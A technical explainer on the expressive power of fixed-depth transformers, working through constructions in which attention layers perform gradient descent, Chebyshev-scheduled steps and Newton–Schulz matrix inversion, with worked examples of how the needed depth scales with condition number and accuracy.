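# What fixed-depth transformers can provably compute, and how the number of layers limits accuracy

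## Transformer layers, matrix functions and what it means to compute with fixed weights

A transformer is a neural network that turns one sequence of vectors into another by passing it through a stack of layers. Large language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini are transformers. Training sets the numbers inside the layers, called weights, which then stay the same for every input. The number of layers is also fixed, so a 12-layer network applies 12 rounds of computation to every input, whether it is easy or hard.

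Unlike a fixed-depth transformer, much of numerical computing uses as many rounds as the problem requires. To invert a large matrix, or to fit a model to data by gradient descent (repeatedly moving an estimate a small distance in the direction that lowers the error), a program starts from a guess and improves it until the error is small enough. Since 2022, a series of proofs has given explicit weights with which successive layers of a transformer carry out successive rounds of a known method. If each round takes one layer, a network with L layers has the same error as the method after L rounds, so the method's speed of convergence determines how many layers this network needs to reach a given accuracy.

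### Inside one layer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of d numbers. The constructions skip this step and put their numerical data straight into the vectors. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) writes a sequence of n tokens as a matrix X with d rows and n columns, one column per token. Here d is the width of the network, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) uses "width" for d times the number of attention heads times the number of bits of precision.

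Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. It has three weight matrices, Q, K and V, which turn each token's vector x into a query Qx, a key Kx and a value Vx. The score of token i for token j is the dot product of the key of i with the query of j. In softmax attention, the standard kind, the layer exponentiates the scores for token j and divides them by their sum, which makes them positive weights that add up to one. Token j then receives the average of all the values under those weights. For the whole sequence at once:

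softmax attention: VX · softmax((KX)ᵀ(QX))

where the softmax acts on each column separately. (Practical transformers also divide the scores by the square root of the key length, and language models mask out later tokens, so that each position draws only on itself and earlier ones.) Take two tokens with scores 0 and 1.10. Their exponentials are 1 and 3, so the weights are 1/4 and 3/4. Double both scores and the weights become 1/10 and 9/10.

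Linear attention leaves the softmax out:

linear attention: VX · (KX)ᵀ(QX)

In linear attention, the weights in the example are the scores themselves, 0 and 1.10, so doubling the scores doubles the weights. The weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. Since the input X appears three times in the product, the output is a cubic polynomial in X. Many of the proofs use linear attention because it multiplies and adds matrices, which is most of what numerical linear algebra does. The exponentials and division in softmax attention complicate this. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) describes dropping the softmax as its only departure from the standard attention layer, but the departure is considerable because the models people use have the softmax.

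A layer usually has several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own Q, K and V. The layer adds the sum of their outputs to X instead of replacing X. This addition, called the residual connection, suits iterative methods well because they also compute each new estimate by adding a correction to the old one.

After attention comes the feed-forward step, which treats each column y on its own and replaces it with

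y + W₂ · ReLU(W₁y + b₁) + b₂

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. One attention step plus one feed-forward step make a layer, although some constructions have attention alone. The formulas here also omit layer normalization, a rescaling of the vectors that speeds up training. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that, depending on how one models it, normalization can change drastically what a transformer is able to compute.

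### Sequential steps and loops

A layer can process all tokens in parallel, computing all n² scores at once and then all n averages. But the second layer can't start until the first has finished. Longer inputs and greater width therefore add work that runs in parallel, while only depth adds sequential steps.

A single step can still do a lot. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers (2026)* gives the example of parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Going through a string of n bits one at a time takes about n steps. A transformer can instead combine neighbouring bits into pairs in its first layer, pairs into fours in its second, and so on, which takes log₂ n layers, or ten layers for 1,024 bits.

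Other problems seem impossible to regroup in this way. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares a stack of easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard puzzle. The total work may be the same, but extra processors speed up only the easy puzzles, because each blank in the hard one depends on the others. The paper adds that a parallel method may still solve an inherently serial problem approximately, and accurately enough for practical use, which matters for numerical work. The number of layers a problem needs therefore depends on how much error is acceptable.

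A transformer can perform more sequential steps by reusing the same weights. A language model that writes out intermediate text runs the whole network again for every token it produces. The theorems about depth and accuracy mostly concern a single pass, so the looped transformer is more relevant to them. It feeds its output back in as input, applying the same layer, or block of layers, T times. Numerical iterations fit this pattern because they apply one rule repeatedly.

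Looping a transformer's layers reduces the number of weights but not the number of layers run in sequence. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth? (2026)* compares language models that all have an effective depth of 20 layers. In the looped models, two layers at each end run once, and a middle block of 8, 4 or 2 layers runs 2, 4 or 8 times, respectively. These models have about 61, 41 and 31 percent of the parameters of the model without loops. Depth is counted the same way in proofs. Giannou and colleagues construct a looped transformer that inverts matrices using a block of 13 layers, so T passes through the block amount to 13T layers in sequence.

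### Functions of a matrix

Inverting a matrix is one example of a matrix function, which extends a function of a single number, such as 1/x, √x or eˣ, to square matrices. The useful definition uses eigenvalues. An eigenvector of A is a direction that A only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. If A = ZDZ⁻¹, where the columns of Z are eigenvectors and D is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, then f(A) = Z f(D) Z⁻¹, with f applied to each number on the diagonal. Nicholas Higham's *What Is a Matrix Function?* (2020) explains that applying f to each entry of A instead gives a result that does not obey the rules of matrix algebra.

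The matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 3 and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. The formula then gives f(A) the diagonal entries (f(3) + f(1))/2 and the off-diagonal entries (f(3) − f(1))/2. For f(x) = 1/x these are 2/3 and −1/3, and the resulting matrix is the inverse of A. For the square root they are about 1.366 and 0.366. Taking the reciprocal of each entry of A instead gives the matrix with rows (1/2, 1) and (1, 1/2), which is not the inverse of A.

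The eigenvalue definition also reduces the network's task to approximating a function of one variable. Multiplying and adding copies of A yields a polynomial p(A). If A is symmetric, p(A) has the same eigenvectors as A, and its eigenvalues are p(λ), where λ ranges over the eigenvalues of A. The distance between p(A) and f(A), measured as the most their difference can stretch a unit vector, is therefore the largest gap between p(λ) and f(λ). For example, a polynomial that is close to 1/x everywhere between 1 and 3 approximates the inverse of every symmetric matrix with eigenvalues in that range, whatever the matrix's size.

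### Linear regression from examples in the prompt

The task that researchers have studied most closely in this connection is in-context learning, which does not look like matrix inversion at first. It means carrying out a new task from examples in the prompt, with the weights unchanged. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, reduced it to a form that can be analysed. They drew a hidden vector w at random and filled a prompt with random inputs x₁, …, x_k, each followed by its label y_i = wᵀx_i. The prompt ended with one more input, whose label the network had to predict.

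They trained a transformer with 12 layers, 8 heads and width 256 on such prompts, with 20-dimensional inputs. Least squares, the best estimator for this problem, makes no error once it has 20 examples, because the labels contain no noise. The transformer's squared error, divided by the dimension, was 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40. It could not have achieved this by recalling a hidden vector from training, because even the best-fitting of the 32 million used in training would have left an error of about 0.2.

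When the examples determine w, the least-squares estimate is S⁻¹b, where S is the sum of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ and b is the sum of the vectors y_i x_i. The inverse is a matrix function, and a network that solves the task for arbitrary prompts must therefore approximate its effect, whatever method it uses.

Garg and colleagues give each x and each y in the prompt its own token. In their construction, von Oswald and colleagues put x_i and y_i together in one column, with a zero in place of the query's label, so each example's input and label start out paired.

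### Error, conditioning and speed of convergence

Garg and colleagues measure error as an average over random prompts. Constructive theorems usually bound the largest error over a stated set of inputs, which is stricter because an average can be low even when errors on rare inputs are large. Below, ε is the largest error allowed.

The condition number, κ, often determines how difficult a set of inputs is. MathWorks' *What Is the Condition Number of a Matrix* (2017) defines it as the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector, divided by the least. The matrix A above has κ = 3. The matrix with rows (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) has eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01, so κ = 199. Higham's companion article, *What Is a Condition Number?* (2020), explains that a small relative change in a matrix can change its inverse by a relative amount up to about κ times as large. In regression, κ is large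 when the example inputs hardly vary in some direction, so the data barely determine that part of w. A large κ also makes iterative methods less effective, since the same rule must work for both the largest and the smallest eigenvalue.

Methods differ in how quickly they reduce the error. Under linear convergence, each step multiplies the error by roughly the same constant below one. In the worked example in Driscoll and Braun's *Fixed-point iteration*, the constant is about 0.41, and twelve steps reduce the error from 0.6 to about 0.000005. Under quadratic convergence, each step squares the error, up to a constant factor.

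A quadratic method's advantage over a linear one grows as the target error shrinks. If both start at an error of 1/2, and each step halves the error in the linear method and squares it in the quadratic one, the linear method needs 9, 19 and 39 steps to get below one thousandth, one millionth and one trillionth. The quadratic method needs 4, 5 and 6. In general, the number of steps needed to reach an error of ε grows like log(1/ε) for the linear method and log log(1/ε) for the quadratic one. Squaring reduces the error only if it is already below one, so a quadratic method needs a suitable starting point.

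### What a constructive theorem asserts

*Graph Transformers Dream of Electric Flow* (Cheng, Carin and Sra, 2024) proves a result that can serve as an example. An electrical network is a graph, and its Laplacian is a symmetric matrix that records which nodes are connected and the resistance of each connection. If ψ is the vector of currents entering and leaving the network at each node, multiplying ψ by the pseudoinverse of the Laplacian gives the voltages. The pseudoinverse inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zero eigenvalue at zero.

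Their statement runs as follows. For any step size δ and any number of layers L, there are weights for a linear-attention transformer such that, for every connected graph whose Laplacian has no eigenvalue above 1/δ, the output differs from the true voltages by at most

exp(−δLλ/2) / √λ · ‖ψ‖

where λ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue and ‖ψ‖ the length of ψ.

The theorem introduces the weights before the graph, so one set of weights must handle every graph in the class. If each graph and each ψ could have its own weights, the theorem would be trivial, because a network could output an answer stored in its weights, whatever the input. However, in the simplest version of the construction, each token's vector has one coordinate for every edge of the graph, so a graph with more edges needs larger weight matrices. The result then concerns a family of networks, one for each number of edges.

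The bound also shows how many layers are enough for this construction to reach a given accuracy. With the largest permitted step, δλ equals 1/κ and the exponential becomes exp(−L/(2κ)). For that factor to fall to one millionth, L must be at least 277 when κ is 10, and 2,764 when κ is 100. A different construction may need far fewer layers.

Some existence theorems tie the error to depth less tightly. Padmanabhan and Brugiapaglia (2026), in *Approximating Matrix Functions with Deep Neural Networks and Transformers*, prove that for any ε there is a feed-forward ReLU network that computes the matrix exponential to within ε, for every n-by-n matrix with entries between −M and M. The network may grow as ε shrinks. For 3-by-3 matrices with entries up to 5 and an error of 0.01, their formula allows a width of about 10²¹ hidden units, times an unspecified constant. Universal approximation theorems,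 which state that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, also let the network grow to reach a smaller error.

### Existence, training and use

Such a theorem establishes whether suitable weights exist. A proof that they exist doesn't show that training finds them or that a particular trained model uses them. A trained model that demonstrably uses such weights is evidence of more, because it shows both that they exist and that training can reach them. If a proof shows that no such weights exist, then training can't find them and no trained model uses them.

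Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, measured how much this gap matters by comparing seven theories' predictions about which tasks are easy or hard for transformers with the performance of small transformers trained for each task and of pretrained language models. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that a task is easy. They attribute this partly to the fact that predictions of easiness tend to rest on handcrafted constructions, which training may not find. On parity, for example, their transformers failed to fit even the training examples, which suggests that the obstacle was optimization, not a lack of suitable weights. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) similarly notes that its theorem that transformers can recognize regular languages overestimates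 what they learn in practice.

Failed training is weak evidence against a theorem. The feed-forward networks that Padmanabhan and Brugiapaglia trained were accurate to within 5 percent on fewer than 3 percent of matrices 3 by 3 or larger, but the networks' widest layer had 1,024 units, far narrower than in the proof.

The third question is the hardest to answer from a model's outputs alone. The regression model of Garg and colleagues predicts almost as well as least squares, but this doesn't identify its method, because gradient descent that runs long enough and a direct computation of S⁻¹ both arrive at the least-squares predictions. Looking at the weights helps, although different weights can compute the same function. In linear attention, only certain products of the weight matrices affect the output, so one can multiply one product by a number and divide another by it without changing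 what the network computes. Von Oswald and colleagues correct for this before they compare trained weights with constructed ones. There is much less evidence for language models, and Giannou and colleagues caution that their own way of choosing weights "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained".

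## One step of gradient descent per layer

In the simplest of these constructions, by von Oswald and colleagues, each layer carries out one step of gradient descent for in-context linear regression. The construction uses single-head linear attention without a feed-forward step. The prompt has a column (x_i, y_i) for each of n examples and a last column (x_q, 0) for the query. If each input has m coordinates, the width is m + 1, regardless of n.

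Gradient descent here looks for the vector w that minimizes the average squared error, with a customary factor of one half:

E(w) = (1/2n) Σ (y_i − wᵀx_i)²

Write r_i = y_i − wᵀx_i for the residual, the part of label i that w does not yet account for. The gradient of E is −(1/n) Σ r_i x_i, so a step of size η adds the following vector to w:

Δw = (η/n) Σ r_i x_i

This transformer keeps the residuals where the labels were and updates them, instead of storing and updating w. This is enough because adding Δw to w lowers the residual of example j by Δwᵀx_j, which a layer can compute from the inputs and the current residuals.

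### The weights, multiplied through

The matrices K and Q are identical. They have the m-by-m identity in the upper left corner and zeros elsewhere, so they keep a token's input and erase its last entry. V has a single nonzero entry, −η/n, in the lower right corner. For a token (x, r) this gives:

key and query: (x, 0)

value: (0, −ηr/n)

The score of example i for token j is then x_iᵀx_j. Multiplying each value by its score and adding up gives a vector that is zero except in its last entry. The layer adds this vector to token j, which leaves x_j as it was and changes the last entry to

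r_j − (η/n) Σ r_i x_iᵀx_j = r_j − Δwᵀx_j

This is exactly the residual after a gradient step. Initially w is zero, so the residuals are the labels. The query's last entry also starts at zero, and the layer changes it to −Δwᵀx_q, the negative of the new prediction. Multiplying by −1 at the end recovers the prediction.

After the layer, the prompt again consists of inputs and residuals, so a second layer with the same weights takes a second gradient step. A looped transformer therefore needs only one layer's weights. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) trains one softmax-attention layer to imitate a gradient step and then loops it.

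Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3 and the step size η is 0.2, so η/n is 0.1. Both points lie on the line y = 2x, so the right answer is 6. In the first layer, Σ r_i x_i is 2·1 + 4·2 = 10, so Δw is 1 and the layer subtracts 1·x from the last entry of every token. In the second layer, the sum is 1·1 + 2·2 = 5, so the layer subtracts 0.5·x.

| Layers | Last entry, x = 1 | Last entry, x = 2 | Last entry, query | Prediction | Error |
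|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 5.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | −5.625 | 5.625 | 0.375 |

Each layer halves the error because the step multiplies it by 1 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, where 2.5 is the average of 1² and 2². Getting within 0.001 of the answer takes 13 layers.

The sums in the attention layer run over the examples only, whereas ordinary attention would also include the query's own column. Including it would make no difference in the first layer, where the query's last entry is zero. In the second layer, it would add −3·3·3 = −27 to a sum that should be 15, and the prediction would drop to 1.8 instead of rising to 4.5. Von Oswald and colleagues regard leaving the query out of the keys and values as a minor deviation from full attention, but a deep network with these weights depends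 on it.

The format of the prompt matters less, because if inputs and labels are in separate tokens, one extra attention layer can copy each label next to its input, provided the tokens also carry their positions. A feed-forward step before the attention can also replace each x with a nonlinear function of x, and the same attention weights then perform gradient descent on the transformed inputs.

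Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, also construct a transformer that performs gradient descent, but they use standard layers, with softmax, feed-forward steps and layer normalization, and give each input and each label its own token. A single layer can perform one of a few elementary operations, such as copying numbers from one token to another, multiplying or dividing. The attention does the copying and the feed-forward step does most of the arithmetic, though its products are only approximate. A constant number of these layers makes one gradient step on one example. A pass through n examples therefore takes on the order of n layers, whereas the layer of von Oswald and colleagues uses all n examples at once. Gradient descent is thus possible with softmax, but this construction needs many more layers.

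### How many layers a fixed step size needs

When inputs have several coordinates, the matrix H = S/n takes the place of the average square, where S is again the sum of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ. Suppose that the labels are exactly w*ᵀx_i for some hidden vector w*. One step multiplies the error in w by I − ηH, so after L layers the prediction falls short of the true label by

w*ᵀ(I − ηH)ᴸ x_q

Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, each layer multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. After L layers, w is p(H) applied to (1/n) Σ y_i x_i, where p(λ) = (1 − (1 − ηλ)ᴸ)/λ is a polynomial. As L grows, p(λ) approaches 1/λ, so the network is in effect approximating the inverse of H.

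A good η would be easy to choose for a single known prompt. In the example above, a step size of 0.4 gives the exact answer in one layer, since 1 − 0.4 × 2.5 is zero. But η is part of the weights, which are the same for every prompt. If η stays at 0.2 and the examples change to (2, 4) and (4, 8), which lie on the same line, the average squared input is 10. Each layer then multiplies the error by −1, so the predictions alternate between 12 and 0, starting with 12, and never converge.

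A guarantee therefore needs a class of prompts. Let it contain all those for which the eigenvalues of H lie between α and β, and let κ = β/α. With η = 1/β, the factor 1 − ηλ lies between 0 and 1 − 1/κ, which is at most e^(−1/κ). After L layers the error is then at most

e^(−L/κ) · ‖w*‖ · ‖x_q‖

κ ln(1/ε) layers are enough to keep the error at or below ε · ‖w*‖ · ‖x_q‖. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) gives the count for a looped transformer with half this step size. Halving the step size doubles the constant, but the count is still of order κ log(1/ε).

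Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency*, obtain the same dependence on κ for a reversed form of regression, where the network must produce a vector whose product with the hidden vector equals a given number. The network's error after T loops is at most e^(−T/(2κ)) times the size of that number. The paper responds to an earlier analysis of looped transformers that required the number of examples to grow exponentially with the number of loops, which was odd because more steps of gradient descent ought to help. In the new result, the examples affect the bound only through κ, which for Gaussian inputs gets close to 1 once there are enough examples per dimension.

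The step size 1/β is smaller than the best fixed choice, 2/(α + β), which makes the factors at the two ends of the range equal in size and opposite in sign. Each layer then multiplies the error by at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). For large κ, this halves the number of layers needed, but that number still grows in proportion to κ.

### Varying the step size from layer to layer

A transformer without loops can have different weights in each layer, and hence different step sizes η₁, …, η_L. The fraction of the error that remains at eigenvalue λ is then

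(1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) ⋯ (1 − η_Lλ)

This is a polynomial of degree L that equals 1 at λ = 0 and vanishes at each 1/η. Choosing step sizes amounts to choosing where it vanishes, and the task is to keep it as small as possible over the whole range from α to β. The solution is classical. It is the Chebyshev polynomial, rescaled to the range, which swings back and forth between equal heights above and below zero. Its zeros are

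(β + α)/2 + (β − α)/2 · cos((2k − 1)π/(2L)), for k = 1, …, L

and the step sizes are their reciprocals. Gatmiry and colleagues put these step sizes into the layers and prove that order √κ log(1/ε) layers suffice for every prompt in the class. The square root comes from the height of the swings, which is at most

2 · ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))ᴸ

With two layers and eigenvalues between 0.1 and 1, the zeros are 0.868 and 0.232, and the step sizes are 1.152 and 4.314. The product of the two layers' factors is 0.503 at eigenvalue 1 (−0.152 × −3.314), 0.503 at 0.1 (0.885 × 0.569), and −0.503 at the midpoint, 0.55. So at most about half the error remains at any eigenvalue in the range, compared with up to 0.67 of it after two layers with the best fixed step and up to 0.81 after two layers with step size 1.

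The difference is much larger at high accuracy. Suppose a matrix H has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, so κ = 10, and the error must fall to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ of its initial value. The natural logarithm of 1/(1.4 × 10⁻⁶) is 13.479. For the Chebyshev steps, the factor of 2 in the formula raises this to 14.172.

| Step sizes | Fraction left after L layers | Calculation | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every layer | 0.9ᴸ | 13.479 / 0.1054 = 127.9 | 128 |
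| 2/1.1 ≈ 1.818 in every layer | (9/11)ᴸ | 13.479 / 0.2007 = 67.2 | 68 |
| Chebyshev | about 2/1.925ᴸ | 14.172 / 0.6549 = 21.6 | 22 |

In the first row, one layer eliminates the error at eigenvalue 1, and the other 127 layers are needed only to reduce the error at eigenvalue 0.1. If the smaller eigenvalue were 0.01, making κ = 100, the three layer counts would be 1,342, 674 and 71. The first two would grow about tenfold and the third a little over threefold.

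The network needs 22 layers because it must work for every matrix with eigenvalues between 0.1 and 1. If every prompt's matrix had only the eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, two layers with step sizes 1 and 10 would remove the error completely, since (1 − λ)(1 − 10λ) is zero at both. But at λ = 0.55 the product is 0.45 × (−4.5), or about −2, so the same two layers would roughly double the error.

Gatmiry and colleagues prove that minimizing the training loss can lead to weights of this sort. They construct a distribution of training prompts for which some loss-minimizing weights give an error that grows exponentially with depth on other prompts from the same range of eigenvalues. A looped transformer reuses one set of weights, so it can't fit its zeros to individual eigenvalues. Gatmiry and colleagues show that it generalizes across nearly the whole range, as long as the training prompts include large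 eigenvalues often enough in every direction. With these layers, however, looping raises the number of layers needed back to κ log(1/ε).

Varying the step size between layers also makes the intermediate predictions unreliable. If the two-layer Chebyshev network takes its larger step first, the error at eigenvalue 1 more than triples before the second layer brings it down to half its original value. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that, among networks of this kind, only those with equal weights in every layer can reduce the average error at every layer for all covariance matrices. The residuals partly help anyone who wants to stop early on easy prompts, because they remain in the prompt and, once they are small enough, the prediction is provably close to the right answer.

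All the layers so far leave the inputs x_i unchanged. The same paper proves a matching lower bound, which shows that order √κ is the best possible dependence on κ for such layers. Linear attention that also modifies the inputs can achieve a much better dependence, for instance by Newton–Schulz iteration.

### The best that one layer can do

The weights above were all chosen by hand. For a single layer of linear attention, the weights that minimize the average squared error over random prompts are also known exactly. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves that one step of preconditioned gradient descent attains this minimum when the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the hidden vector comes from a standard Gaussian, and the labels have no noise. Preconditioning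 multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix A, which here replaces the identity block in Q, so the scores become x_iᵀAx_j.

The best A has the same eigenvectors as Σ. Where Σ has the eigenvalue λ, A has

1 / ( λ(n + 1)/n + t/n )

where t is the sum of all the eigenvalues of Σ. With many examples this is close to 1/λ, so the layer takes long steps in directions where the inputs vary little. With few examples it is more cautious. If Σ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, the best step sizes in the two directions are 0.98 and 8.9 for 100 examples, but 0.83 and 4.5 for 10. The layer can treat the directions differently only because every prompt comes from the same Σ, whose eigenvectors the weights can therefore encode. The Chebyshev construction has no such information and works whichever way the eigenvectors point.

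Such a result is hard to prove because the weight matrices multiply one another, which makes the loss a non-convex function of the weights. (A convex function has no local minima other than its global ones.) Ahn and colleagues split the loss into m terms, one for each coordinate of the hidden vector, and rewrite each term as a convex function of a product of weights. They find the minimum of each term by setting its gradient to zero, then give a single set of weights that attains all m minima.

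If Σ is the identity matrix, the preconditioned step reduces to ordinary gradient descent with step size n/(n + m + 1). The average squared error, divided by the dimension m, is then (m + 1)/(n + m + 1). For 20-dimensional inputs and 40 examples, the step size is 0.66 and the error is 0.34. The 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues had an error of 0.0006 in the same setting. Even the best possible single linear-attention layer would need 2,079 examples to bring its error down to 0.01.

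Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the labels and draw both the inputs and the hidden vector from standard Gaussians. They show that every set of weights with minimal loss performs one step of gradient descent, which is somewhat stronger than Ahn and colleagues' result that one such set does. Their proof instead uses the fact that, with this noise, the best possible predictor is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large w. Minimizing the loss then means getting as close as possible to the ridge solution on average. A single layer cannot match that solution exactly, because ridge regression requires a matrix inverse and the w that the layer can produce is at most quadratic in the inputs. The closest vector it can produce is a multiple of Σ y_i x_i, which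 is a gradient step from zero. In the convention used here, the best step size is n/(n + m + 1 + σ²), which shrinks as the labels get noisier.

These results depend more on the distribution of the inputs than on how the labels are generated. When Mahankali and colleagues give the inputs a general covariance matrix Σ, and the hidden vector the covariance Σ⁻¹, the best layer again needs a preconditioner. When a neural network with random weights generates the labels, the best layer still takes one gradient step for linear regression, presumably because a single layer cannot use any more complicated structure. Ahn and colleagues replace linear attention with attention that applies ReLU to the scores. For standard Gaussian inputs, and with one row of the combined key and query weights set to zero, this changes only the step size.

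Training may not reach weights that minimize the loss. For one linear-attention layer, *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, reaches a global minimum from suitable starting weights.

Much less is known about deeper networks. For two layers with standard Gaussian data, and with weights restricted to symmetric preconditioners, Ahn and colleagues prove that two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate can attain the minimum. For L layers, they show only that the loss becomes arbitrarily flat at some weights that perform L gradient steps preconditioned by multiples of Σ⁻¹. Flatness is necessary for a minimum but does not guarantee one. They also show that the loss can have several such flat points.

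## Inverting a matrix by squaring the error

Gradient descent with step size 1 multiplies the error by I − H at every layer, so 128 layers multiply it by (I − H)¹²⁸. Repeated squaring reaches the same power in seven steps, starting with (I − H)² and (I − H)⁴. Newton–Schulz iteration, a 1933 method for inverting matrices, squares its error at each step. It uses only multiplication and subtraction, and a transformer can carry out one step in one or two layers.

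### Why the residual squares

Let A be the matrix to invert and X the current estimate of its inverse. The residual R = I − AX is zero when X is exact. (It is a matrix, unlike the residuals of single examples in gradient descent.) Since AX = I − R, the inverse of A equals X(I − R)⁻¹. If every eigenvalue of R is below 1 in absolute value, the second factor is a geometric series:

A⁻¹ = X(I + R + R² + R³ + …)

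Newton–Schulz iteration keeps the first two terms. Its next estimate is X(I + R), which equals X(2I − AX), and the new residual is

I − AX(I + R) = I − (I − R)(I + R) = R²

After k steps, the residual is the initial one raised to the power 2ᵏ.

Papers on transformers often call Newton–Schulz iteration "Newton's iteration" or "iterative Newton". Newton's method in optimization is a different algorithm, but it needs a matrix inverse at every step. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses Newton–Schulz iteration to compute that inverse for logistic regression.

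If A again has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1 and we start from X = I, the initial residual I − A has eigenvalues 0 and 0.9. The estimate is already correct at eigenvalue 1, but at eigenvalue 0.1 it must grow from 1 to 10.

| Steps | Residual at eigenvalue 0.1 | Estimate of 1/0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 3.44 |
| 3 | 0.430 | 5.70 |
| 4 | 0.185 | 8.15 |
| 5 | 0.0343 | 9.66 |
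| 6 | 0.00118 | 9.988 |
| 7 | 0.0000014 | 9.999986 |

Seven steps reach the target error of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. Gradient descent needed 128 layers to reach it with step size 1, and 22 with Chebyshev steps. The estimate after seven steps is the same degree-127 polynomial in A that 128 gradient steps of size 1 produce.

Each gradient-descent layer raises the degree of the polynomial by only one. Newton–Schulz iteration multiplies the estimate by itself, so each step roughly doubles the degree. The √κ lower bound for layers that leave the inputs unchanged therefore does not apply to it.

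### The number of steps

Suppose that A is symmetric with eigenvalues between α and β, that κ = β/α, and that the iteration starts from X = I/β. The eigenvalues of the initial residual lie between 0 and 1 − 1/κ, so after k steps the residual is at most

(1 − 1/κ)^(2ᵏ) ≤ e^(−2ᵏ/κ)

This is no larger than ε once 2ᵏ reaches κ ln(1/ε), or in other words once

k ≥ log₂ κ + log₂ ln(1/ε)

Newton–Schulz iteration therefore needs on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε) steps, which is the logarithm of the number of layers that gradient descent needs with a fixed step size. If the smaller eigenvalue in the example were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the iteration would need 11 steps instead of 7.

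The log κ term comes from a slow early phase. While X is far too small in some direction, AX is close to zero there and X(2I − AX) is close to 2X, so each step roughly doubles the estimate in that direction. Reaching the right size takes about log₂ κ doublings, after which squaring reduces the residual quickly. In the table, the first four steps lower the residual from 0.9 to 0.19, and the last three lower it more than 100,000-fold. An eighth step would bring it to 1.9 × 10⁻¹². With κ equal to one million, reaching 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ takes 24 steps, about 20 of which are doublings. *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025) proves that an update rule found in trained linear transformers also converges quadratically after a slow start.

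Starting from a multiple of the identity works here because all the eigenvalues are positive. For other invertible matrices, the usual starting point is X = cAᵀ, where c lies strictly between 0 and 2/σ² and σ is the largest singular value of A. The eigenvalues of the initial residual I − cAAᵀ then all lie between −1 and 1, but they depend on the squares of the singular values, so κ² replaces κ and the doubling phase lasts twice as long. In the example, starting from X = A gives an initial residual of 0.99 at eigenvalue 0.1, and the iteration needs 11 steps.

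### Keeping more terms of the series

Keeping n terms of the geometric series instead of two gives the estimate X(I + R + … + Rⁿ⁻¹), whose residual is Rⁿ. Giannou and colleagues note that these higher-order methods change the base of the logarithms in the step count from 2 to n. The early phase is also shorter, because X roughly triples per step when n is 3.

For the example, the third-order method leaves a residual of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ after four steps and 7.6 × 10⁻¹² after five, so it needs five steps instead of seven. But each step takes three matrix multiplications instead of two, for a total of 15 instead of 14. The method may not save layers either. The third-order rule contains the product XAXAX, and a linear-attention head multiplies only three matrices, so a layer whose tokens hold just X and A can't complete a third-order step. If the step takes two layers, those layers cube the residual,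 while two ordinary one-layer steps would raise it to the fourth power.

### Two linear-attention layers per step

For an m-by-m matrix A, Giannou and colleagues use m tokens of width 4m, so the token matrix consists of four m-by-m blocks stacked vertically. Token j holds column j of X, column j of A, m zeros for working space, and column j of the identity matrix.

The first layer computes AX. Its values come from the block with A, its keys from the identity and its queries from X, so the score of token i for token j is the i-th entry of column j of X. Token j receives the sum of the columns of A weighted by these scores, which is column j of AX. The value matrix places this column in the working space.

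The second layer has two heads. The first takes its values from X, its keys from the identity and its queries from −AX, so it adds −XAX to the first block. The second uses the identity for both keys and queries, so each token receives only its own value. This head adds X to the first block and subtracts AX from the working space. The residual connection also preserves the original X, so the first block now contains 2X − XAX, the next estimate.

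| Block | Before the step | After the first layer | After the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | 2X − XAX |
| 2 | A | A | A |
| 3 | 0 | AX | 0 |
| 4 | I | I | I |

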